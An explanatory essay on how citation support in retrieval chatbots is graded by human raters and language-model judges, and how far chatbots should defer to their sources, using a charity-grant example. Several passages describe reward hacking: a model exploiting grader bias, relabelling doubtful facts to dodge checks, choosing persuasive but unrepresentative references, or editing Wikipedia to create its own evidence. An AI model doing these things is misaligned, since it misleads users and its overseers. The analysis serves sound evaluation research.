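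Training a chatbot on the strict rater's marks would teach it to stop after giving the two dates, while training it on the hurried rater's marks would teach it to draw conclusions whether or not they were correct.

Developers could ask raters to say when they are unsure. In *VeriTrail* (2025), agreement between raters fell to 0.38 on claims where at least one rater had reported doubt, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. Precise categories may also help raters agree. Two raters for *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) sorted scientific citations into types such as numeric errors and over-generalisations with a kappa of 0.76, though on only 15 examples.

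### Automatic checks of support

ALCE uses an entailment model, which scores how likely a claim is to follow from a passage. The claim counts as supported if the score is high enough. A general language model can do the same job when given written instructions.

The largest comparisons with human raters come from TREC, an annual evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) covers answers from 45 systems to 36 questions. Trained raters and GPT-4o each compared sentences with the first passage cited for them. The instructions suggested an "according to the citation" test like the one from Rashkin and colleagues.

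For 22 of the questions, the raters did not see GPT-4o's labels. The table shows how the 6,742 sentence-passage pairs divided. Some cells are calculated from the published totals.

| | GPT-4o: full support | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater: full support | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Rater: partial | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% |
| Rater: none | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% |

The labels matched 56% of the time. About 34% would have matched by chance, so kappa is roughly 0.33. When the labels differed, GPT-4o gave the higher one in 70% of cases.

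TREC awards one point for full support and half a point for partial support. If GPT-4o did the marking, sentences that raters judged unsupported would earn 0.39 points on average, compared with 0.85 for those they judged fully supported. Training on GPT-4o's marks would still favour good citations, but it would penalise bad ones much less than training on the raters' marks.

The raters weren't always right, though. Thakur and colleagues had another person re-examine 537 of the disagreements. On the questions where raters had worked without GPT-4o's labels, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original rater 31% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that language models could replace human raters for this task. But one extra judge is weak evidence, especially as this one also tended to favor one label. On the disputed pairs, the original raters most often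 chose "no support", GPT-4o "partial support" and the extra judge "full support".

Some human errors came from careless reading. One rater found no support for the statement that the singers Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. Another accepted a claim about Swift's relationship with Harry Styles that the passage didn't support. Thakur and colleagues suspect that raters sometimes rely on what they already know, which a citation-bound chatbot is supposed to avoid. GPT-4o sometimes missed information at the end of a sentence, or gave partial credit because the passage had a similar theme.

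On the other 14 questions, raters saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The raters may have used the labels to catch their own mistakes, or they may have deferred to the model.

Automatic graders do better at ranking whole systems. In the 2024 test, GPT-4o and the raters put about nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order (Kendall's tau above 0.79). *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) again found similar rankings, with GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, as the grader. The model scored nearly every system higher than the raters did, but by varying amounts. One system got 0.41 from the raters and 0.68 from the model, which moved it from 28th place to 16th.

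Averaging over many answers cancels random grading mistakes, in training as well as in rankings, but not a consistent bias, such as giving credit for a passage because it is on the right topic. A chatbot can learn to exploit such a bias.

Even an accurate support grader would give high scores to some poor answers. In 2025, the system that raters gave the highest support score, 0.84, came last for content among the 20 systems whose content people had graded by hand, covering only 16% of the subtopics they were looking for. The system with the best content covered 70% and had a support score of 0.36.

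### Invented and damaged references

Early tests by Chen and colleagues suggested that adding a reference to an answer could make a language-model judge favor it, whether or not the reference was relevant. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) describes this finding but could not reproduce it with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Adding real references didn't help an answer win, and the judge often called them "unnecessary" and lowered the score.

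In a test from *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a model adds a citation of a plausible but invented book to an answer. The citation has a random surname and year, a title containing the topic's keywords, and a page number. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) used the test's data on six recent judge models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. The invented citations changed about 29% of the judges' verdicts. Some of those changes were noise, since across all the biases tested, the judges changed about 9% of their verdicts when asked the same thing again.

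When a verdict changed, it moved away from the answer with the invented citation 89% of the time, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues had found. The judges may have marked down any stray reference, as GPT-4o-mini did, without recognising these citations as fakes. The 89% also depends on which answers received the citations, since a verdict can't move towards an answer the judge has already chosen.

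Hou and colleagues tested whether judges notice damage to existing references. They took pairs of answers to 169 research questions and altered the reference list, but not the text, of one answer in each pair. Four open models then judged the pairs without access to the sources.

| Change to the reference list | Drop in preference for the altered answer |
|---|---|
| Future years, wrong past years or scrambled titles | 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points |
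| Links swapped between references | 2.0 to 4.0 points, significant for two of the four judges |

Swapped links are arguably the worst of these errors for a reader, because every title then leads to the wrong page. A scrambled title looks bad, but the reader can still open the source. The judges also penalised wrong past years more than future ones, although a future date is obviously an error. That is hard to explain if they were checking whether the references made sense.

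### What preference votes reward

Search Arena was a public website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots with web search and voted for the answer they preferred. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed about 12,000 votes on 13 models from March to May 2025. They modelled the chance that answer A beats answer B as

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s* + β*d*)),

where *s* is the difference in strength between the models and *d* is the difference in some feature, such as the number of citations, on a normalised scale. For citations, β was 0.209. If the models were equally strong, an answer one unit ahead on citations would therefore win about 55% of the time.

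Miroyan and colleagues had a language model compare claims with the cited pages in about 800 conversations to test whether the type of citation affected votes. Citations that supported the claim (β = 0.29) and irrelevant citations (β = 0.27) both corresponded to a win rate of about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. A developer who trained a chatbot on these votes would reward irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones.

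The votes don't prove that people preferred answers because of their irrelevant citations. Longer answers also won more often, and a long, thorough answer is likely to contain more citations of every kind. The "irrelevant" category also included citations for claims that the chatbot had inferred from a page and that differed slightly from what the page said. Some voters may have liked the inference and ignored the citation.

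Researchers who vote on answers in their own field seem to have different preferences. In 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, Hou and colleagues found that an answer with more citations was typically only 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that drew on more varied sources was typically only 1.8 points more likely to win. In the smaller set of 169 comparisons, experts also marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list. The four language-model judges did not penalize this as strongly.

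Both the researchers and the public on Search Arena could open the cited sources, so access alone doesn't explain the difference. Expertise or the kind of question may matter.

Experts' overall preferences are an imprecise way to check citations. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five paid experts ranked research reports three at a time, taking 45 to 50 minutes per set. They agreed on 55% of comparisons, with ties allowed. Hwang and colleagues recommend using such preferences only to compare whole systems, and asking raters about citations separately.

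### When a correct conclusion loses marks

A grading rule can penalise inference even if every grader applies it perfectly. TREC's support scores count a sentence without a citation as unsupported, and consider only the first passage cited for any other sentence. Here is how they would treat an answer to the grant question under the 24-month rule:

| Sentence | Cites | Grader reads | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
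| Applicants need 24 months of registration by 1 February 2027. | Guide | Guide | 1 |
| Your charity registered on 10 March 2025. | Register | Register | 1 |
| You will have 22 months and 22 days, so you do not qualify. | Guide, register | Guide | 0 or 0.5 |

The chatbot would score 100% if it stopped after two sentences. Adding the only sentence that answers the question lowers the score to 67% or 83%. The ALCE benchmark avoids this problem by joining the cited passages before checking them. Thakur and colleagues tried showing GPT-4o several passages at once, but had the impression that it judged better with one at a time.

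TREC's content scores have a similar gap. Graders check each answer against a list of facts extracted from the retrieved documents. A conclusion that no document states is unlikely to be on the list, so it will probably receive no credit, however useful it is.

A reference answer can also be wrong, as the specialists' solutions in *TheoPhysEval* sometimes were. It can go out of date too. Suppose a developer wrote "No" as the reference answer to the grant question before the funder cut the requirement to 18 months. A chatbot that answers "Yes" from the new guide now gets no marks, while one that repeats the old rule gets full marks. A support grader would pass both answers if each cited the guide it used.

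A language model used as a grader could in principle notice that the reference material was out of date. Shah, Kakade and Patel tested this with technical standards for the internet in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026). They wrote answers citing a standard that had since been replaced, and gave the graders the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old standard and the new one. Neither abstract mentioned the replacement, so the graders had to infer it. In another version, the graders also saw a line from an incomplete official record, which listed the old standard as still in force.

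| Judge | Outdated citations caught without the record (of 24) | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges had the same evidence both times, but the record stopped them from acting on much of it. When warned that the record might be incomplete, every judge except Gemma recovered most of the catches it had lost. The warning also brought back false alarms, with judges objecting to standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. Shah and colleagues suspect that the judges treat a close resemblance between two documents as a sign that one has replaced the other, which isn't always right.

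A faulty record could make judges reject a correct answer. The experiment didn't test this, because the record was always right about the documents cited in the correct answers the judges saw. If the record still listed the 24-month guide as current, a chatbot that had correctly worked out that the new guide replaced it might lose marks for saying so. However, Shah and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues in which judges often ignored an incorrect reference answer.

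## How far a chatbot should defer to its sources

A grader can reward only the behaviour its instructions describe, so a developer first has to decide how much weight a chatbot should give its sources. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents about how they want their models to behave, and neither company makes answering only from cited sources the default.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

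In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, Askell and Carlsmith describe the values the company wants its Claude models to have. They want Claude to be as sure of a claim as the evidence and arguments justify, even when a government agency or scientific institution takes a different view, and to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. They consider it dishonest to give a deliberately vague answer to avoid controversy.

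Anthropic wants Claude to be careful with its influence. Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. It should therefore offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions.

Suppose the FAQ page on the grant funder's website lists charities registered in March 2025 as eligible, although the guide's 24-month rule excludes them. A chatbot that followed the constitution would point out the mismatch and show the dates. Telling the charity that the page is wrong would go too far. The funder decides who can apply, so its statement of its own rule largely settles what the rule is, and it may have meant to make an exception. By contrast, a chatbot can weigh a health agency's statement about whether a drug works against other evidence, because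 the drug's effect doesn't depend on what the agency publishes.

OpenAI puts more weight on sources in its *Model Spec* (2025). On factual questions, it wants its models to use evidence from reliable sources, emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support, and give citations "when appropriate". Developers can override these defaults, for instance by telling a model to answer only from supplied documents.

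OpenAI doesn't expect a source for every claim. In one of its examples, a user asks for an MD5 hash, a string of characters that a standard formula produces from a piece of text. The model may give the hash of "hello" from memory, and one approved answer adds that the value is widespread on the web and that the model is recalling it. If the user asks for the hash of "gremlin", which the model probably hasn't memorised, it should recommend a tool that computes hashes.

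OpenAI also ranks possible responses, from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. The ranking does not depend on whether a source supports the answer. By this standard, a strict chatbot's "not found" is worse than a correct inference but better than a mistaken one.

These details come from the version of 27 October 2025. OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026, so some wording may have changed. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the revision clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added the section "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

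The 2025 version already had an example of a false premise, in which a user asks, "So you know how the Earth is flat?" The model should mention the scientific consensus and ask why the user wants to know. If the user replies that the horizon looks flat, the model can explain that a departing ship's hull disappears before its masts, which the user can check without trusting any authority. If the user insists without giving a reason, the model should maintain its position without trying to persuade them.

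An unsupported premise is different because it may be true. Suppose the charity asks, "Since the funder waives the rule for small charities, can we apply?" If no document mentions a waiver, the chatbot should say so, but it has no basis for claiming that no waiver exists.

Both documents describe goals. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and Askell and Carlsmith accept that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, when GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were given a false sentence on its own, they followed it at least 98% of the time. That is more deference than either company seems to want, though the models may have treated the task as a reading exercise.

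### The case for deference

Anyone who opens the funder's guide can confirm the 24-month rule in a minute, without knowing anything about grants. Checking a rule that a model recalled takes expertise or a new search. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) makes a similar argument about the people who rated its browsing model's answers. When a claim is technical, subjective or vague, raters find it very hard to judge whether it is true. They can much more easily judge whether a set of sources supports it, and they agree with each other more often when they do.

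But most readers never open a source, and Nakano and colleagues warned that citations make answers look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely on them too much. The few readers who do check could protect the rest by reporting mistakes, but that depends on how many people see the same mistake. If one reader in a hundred checks, the chance that at least one person checks a mistake is over 99% when 500 people see it, but only about 5% when five do. The charity's question about its own registration is closer to the five-person case.

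Citations also help people work out who was responsible for a mistake. If the charity misses a grant because the chatbot cited an old guide, whoever maintains the document collection can see the problem and remove the guide. If the model recalled the old rule, there is no document to correct.

This works only if the model used the document it cites, since removing a document it never used won't correct its memory. Even then, the funder isn't responsible for everything. It wrote the old guide, but the chatbot's developer built the system that selected that guide over the new one.

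Scale is another reason for caution. Suppose 1,000 charities each ask a different adviser about the rule, and each adviser has a 5% chance of misreading it. About 50 charities will get a wrong answer, and those that compare answers will notice the disagreement. Now suppose they all ask one chatbot, and there is a 5% chance that its model misreads the rule in the same way every time. The expected number of wrong answers is still 50, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000, and if it is 1,000, comparing answers won't reveal the mistake.

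If every chatbot cites the same wrong web page, it can mislead as many people as a mistaken premise inside a model. Nakano and colleagues thought that a system that combines existing sources could entrench existing beliefs. Outsiders can at least find the wrong page and dispute it, whereas they can't inspect a premise inside a model. The number of people a chatbot can mislead is therefore a better reason to make it show its premises than to forbid it from drawing conclusions.

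Askell and Carlsmith also worry that a model's errors can repeat across conversations, but mainly when the model acts independently, such as by alerting the authorities to a suspected fraud. They consider it riskier to act on an unusual conclusion than to discuss it. For example, the charity can still decide what to do if a chatbot tells it that it doesn't qualify, but not if an agent withdraws its application because of the same calculation.

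### The case for inference

A chatbot that can't question its sources will repeat their mistakes. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, WebGPT answered from an unreliable page that a person can make a wish come true "by the power of thought". GPT-3, which had no web access, answered "I have no comment". Nakano and colleagues picked this example to show a failure, but WebGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 overall.

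A strict chatbot could avoid asserting falsehoods by attributing every claim to its source, as in "According to this page, wishes come true." Askell and Carlsmith offer some support for this in the constitution, where they write that Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes the framework clear. By the same reasoning, a chatbot can honestly report what a false page says if users understand that it is only reporting. But people who ask about tarot cards know what kind of answer they will get. A charity that asks "Can we apply?" wants to know whether it can, and will probably treat the answer as a yes or no even if it begins with "According to the guide".

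Many questions also have no stated answer in the sources. Askell and Carlsmith reject the idea that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe, and the grant case shows why. If the chatbot replies "not found", the charity still has to decide whether to apply, so someone there will do the subtraction, perhaps in a hurry. The chatbot is probably at least as reliable as that person at date arithmetic. A supporter of the strict rule could argue that "not found" leaves the charity no worse off, while a wrong inference could cost it a grant. That argument is stronger when the question is how a court would interpret an ambiguous rule, where a refusal and a referral to a lawyer might well be better.

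A chatbot needs judgement even to choose its sources. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a user asking for the population of Paraguay. In the approved answer, the chatbot searches the web and gives a figure of about 6,972,807 for January 2025, from the statistics website Worldometer, based on United Nations data. In the rejected answer, it presents the 2022 national census figure of 6,109,644 as current. OpenAI says this information is probably out of date.

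The first figure is 14% higher than the second. To grow that much in three years or less, the population would have had to grow by over 4% a year, which is extremely fast for any country. Most of the gap is therefore probably a disagreement between the sources, and a newer date doesn't show which source is right. Either chatbot could cite its figure accurately, but a better answer would give both figures and explain that one is a count and the other an estimate.

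Developers can make some of these judgements in advance by limiting a chatbot to sources that people have chosen. This suits a funder whose chatbot answers from a single guide to its own grants. If a chatbot searches the open web, someone has to write general rules about which sites to trust. Nakano and colleagues wrote such rules for their raters and didn't expect everyone to agree with their choices.

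### Sources chosen to persuade

Nakano and colleagues also saw a danger in training WebGPT on ratings from people who judged its answers with the help of references it had collected. This gave the model an incentive to pick references that raters would find convincing, even if they didn't fairly represent the evidence. The researchers saw an early sign of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question, and expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions.

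A strict citation rule doesn't help here, because every claim can have full support. In the grant example, a chatbot could cite the old guide for the 24-month rule and leave out the new one. A rater who sees only the old guide will approve the citation.

Nakano and colleagues suggest debate as a possible remedy, in which developers train models to find evidence for and against a claim. If one model cites the old guide to argue that the charity can't apply, its opponent would search for evidence against that, such as the new guide. This helps only if the opposing evidence is available and the judge can recognise which side has the better case. A judge who doesn't notice the dates on the guides could choose the wrong side.

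A model can build a one-sided argument from its own reasoning as well as from selected sources. Askell and Carlsmith prohibit both in Claude by counting selective emphasis and misleading but technically true statements as deception. To check whether a model follows this rule, an outsider has to know what it left out, so a list of the pages it read but didn't cite would help.

A model might create its own evidence. Nakano and colleagues pointed out that a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to make a reliable-looking reference, and that training would probably reinforce this if the model happened to do it. Their model, WebGPT, could only search and follow links. Some current agents can fill in forms, so developers can no longer rely on that limit in every product.

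### Wikipedia's rule and the grant

Wikipedia bans new conclusions drawn from combined sources for a practical reason, which its no original research policy illustrates with two sentences about the United Nations. In the first, the UN's aim is to keep the peace, "but" there have been 160 wars since its creation. In the second, the aim is the same "and" there have been "only" 160 wars. Both use the same well-sourced facts, yet the first implies that the UN has failed and the second that it has succeeded. A reader who checks the sources can confirm the facts but not which implication is right.

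The date calculation in the grant example doesn't have this weakness, because the same two dates always give the same answer. The policy permits routine calculations if editors agree that the result is correct and "a meaningful reflection of the sources". The figure of 22 months and 22 days is clearly correct, but whether it reflects the sources depends on what the funder means by registration. For instance, a charity that changes its legal form may get a new registration date, and the funder might count the years before the change.

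The line between calculation and research can move when someone adds a fact. In 2010, editors on Wikipedia's no original research noticeboard discussed someone's calculation that a wind farm not yet built would produce an average of 228 megawatts, later 230. One editor's rule of thumb was that a calculation stops being routine as soon as another editor raises reasonable questions about it. Wikipedia's *Counting and sorting are not original research* applies a similar test to counting. Anyone can count the children in *The Brady Bunch*, a television comedy about a large family, but a count of the grains of sand on a beach is open to dispute.

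By this test, "you do not qualify" is a routine answer unless the charity mentions that it re-registered in 2025 after ten years under another legal form. The chatbot should then suggest asking the funder instead of relying on arithmetic.

A chatbot has no fellow editors to raise such questions. The user is the closest substitute, but can object only if the chatbot shows how it reached its answer, as Wikipedia editors sometimes do in a footnote.

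Wikipedia's no original research policy is also a weaker precedent for chatbots than it first appears. Wikipedia leaves out subjects that no reliable source covers, as an encyclopaedia can. But a charity asking a chatbot whether it meets a particular rule would never get an answer under the same policy, because no newspaper or journal will ever report on that. The policy keeps inference out of articles but doesn't cover talk pages, where editors rely on inference when they discuss which sources to trust and what belongs in an article.

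### Information, assumptions and judgements

Intelligence analysts have to draw conclusions that no source states, so their profession has rules for presenting them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets these rules in a directive, *ICD 203*. Analysts must be aware of their own assumptions and reasoning, and their work must meet nine standards of "tradecraft". These include properly describing sources and expressing uncertainty, and distinguishing information from assumptions and judgements, according to *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (2019), a critique of the scale used to grade reports against the directive.

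A grant chatbot could divide up its answer in the same way:

| Statement | Kind | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants need 24 months of registration by 1 February 2027. | Information | Guide |
| Your charity registered on 10 March 2025. | Information | Register |
| The funder counts from the date on the register and makes no exceptions. | Assumption | Neither document mentions this |
| You will have 22 months and 22 days, so you do not qualify. | Judgement | Follows from the statements above |

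A simpler scheme with only "sourced" and "inferred" would probably leave out the assumption, because a chatbot can write "so you do not qualify" without mentioning it. Yet the assumption is the statement the charity is best placed to correct.

An example in OpenAI's Model Spec makes a similar distinction in ordinary sentences. A user asks why Acme Company wants to buy XYZ Corporation. In the approved answer, the model first gives the reported reasons, then others that "might" apply, and adds that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI rejects an answer that states a motive as fact. It also rejects one that dismisses the question as speculation, because that gives the user no useful information.

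Some editors of smaller reference sites would allow labelled inferences, which Wikipedia forbids. A proposal on Tolkien Gateway, an encyclopaedia about J. R. R. Tolkien's works, would let editors include dates and sizes worked out by logic. They would have to tag each one as original research and word it as an approximation or a possibility.

Readers seem to respond to labels, judging by the orange highlighting in Li and Aral's experiment and the red marks on incorrect claims in the study by Law and colleagues. Neither study tested labels that separate sourced claims from inferred ones. These results also raise a concern about wrong labels, because readers may lower their trust when they see a colour, whether or not it is right.

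### How a label can be wrong

The label "From the guide" can mean that the guide supports the claim or that the model took the claim from the guide. Software can check fairly well whether the guide supports a claim, but Abbas and colleagues found that it can't yet reliably check whether the model took the claim from there. A developer who wants a label they can keep accurate should therefore choose wording like "The guide supports this".

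Even an accurate label can mislead. If the chatbot takes "Applicants need 24 months" from an old guide, the label "information" is correct, but a reader may assume the rule is current. Adding the guide's date to the label would help more than changing the category.

A label can also make a claim look weaker than it is. Under the Tolkien Gateway proposal, an editor would have to present a calculated date as an approximation or a possibility. The charity's figure of 22 months and 22 days is exact, and calling it an estimate could lead the charity to hope it will reach 24 months.

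Confidence labels need definitions too. The 2007 version of the intelligence directive told analysts to give their level of confidence in each judgement and explain the basis for it, but it didn't define the levels. According to the National Intelligence University, analysts and agencies then used the term inconsistently and differed over how confidence relates to likelihood. Likelihood is how probable a claim is, while confidence reflects how good the evidence for that estimate is. Someone who has tested a coin thousands of times can be highly confident that heads has a 50% chance. A chatbot with one forum post might reasonably estimate that a 24-month rule is 60% likely, but with low confidence, because one official page could change the estimate. If the chatbot only said "medium confidence", the charity wouldn't know how likely the rule was or how good the evidence was.

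Finally, training could make the labels unreliable. If graders penalise a model for unsupported statements labelled "information" but don't check those labelled "judgement", the model can raise its score by labelling doubtful facts as judgements. To prevent this, graders would have to check whether each judgement follows from the information and assumptions listed with it.

### Showing the steps and the conflicts

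A chatbot that shows its steps lets the user find the one that is wrong. But in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw an AI model's explanation missed most of the wrong answers. A fluent explanation may simply make an answer more convincing, so each step should be something the reader can check alone. In the grant example, that could be the quoted rule, the entry from the register and this calculation:

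- 10 March 2025 to 10 January 2027 is 22 months.
- 10 January to 1 February 2027 is 22 days.

This works for short chains of reasoning. Few users could follow the steps of a black-hole calculation, so the chatbot would do better to provide the program it ran or a proof that other software can check.

When sources disagree, the chatbot can report the conflict and give a reason to prefer one side: "The guide dated 2026 requires 18 months. An older guide requires 24. The newer one probably applies." The charity then knows both figures and can check the dates. Developers can't assume that models will do this unprompted or do it well, because GPT-5.2 struggled with contradictory passages in the test by Sun and colleagues.

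Reporting every conflict between sources would also mislead readers. If the funder's current guide gives 18 months and an anonymous forum post gives 24, presenting them as rival views makes the post look far more credible than it is. OpenAI wants its models to give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how strong the evidence for it is. The post probably deserves no mention unless the charity asks about it.

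### Choosing by question and stakes

A single chatbot can use different modes for different questions, even about the same grant:

| Question | Suitable answer |
|---|---|
| What does the guide require? | A quotation, with the guide's date |
| Do we qualify? | An inference, with the rule, the dates and any assumptions |
| Has the requirement changed? | Each version the search found, with dates, and which one probably applies |
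| Should we apply? | The main considerations, with the decision left to the charity |

Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules in a model, but they think rules make most sense when mistakes may be so serious that people need predictable behaviour they can evaluate, when the model's judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment may encourage people to manipulate the model. They were writing about a model's conduct in general, but the same conditions can help decide whether a whole product should only quote its sources or also draw inferences from them. By these conditions, a strict rule would suit a hospital's drug-dose assistant, a small model that reasons poorly, and a public chatbot that people keep trying to trick into promising refunds.

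OpenAI likewise wants its models to be more cautious when a mistake could do serious harm. Being cautious can mean going beyond what the sources say. If someone describes the symptoms of a stroke and no retrieved page matches them exactly, the chatbot should tell them to call an ambulance, because "not found" could be the most dangerous answer.

A cautious chatbot can sometimes give an uncertain "yes". Suppose the grant is worth £20,000, an eligible applicant has a one in five chance of winning it, and an application takes £400 of staff time. If the charity is eligible, applying is worth £4,000 on average before costs. Applying is therefore worthwhile if the chance of being eligible is above 10% (£400/£4,000).

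Suppose the chatbot estimates an 85% chance that the charity doesn't qualify, and the remaining doubt comes from the assumption about registration dates. If it just answers "no", it discourages an application worth £200 on average (a 15% chance of £4,000, minus the £400 cost of applying). That answer is probably correct, but it leads to a worse decision because it leaves out the assumption and the odds. If the chatbot includes them, the charity can see that the result depends on how the funder counts, and can email the funder to ask before spending anything on an application.
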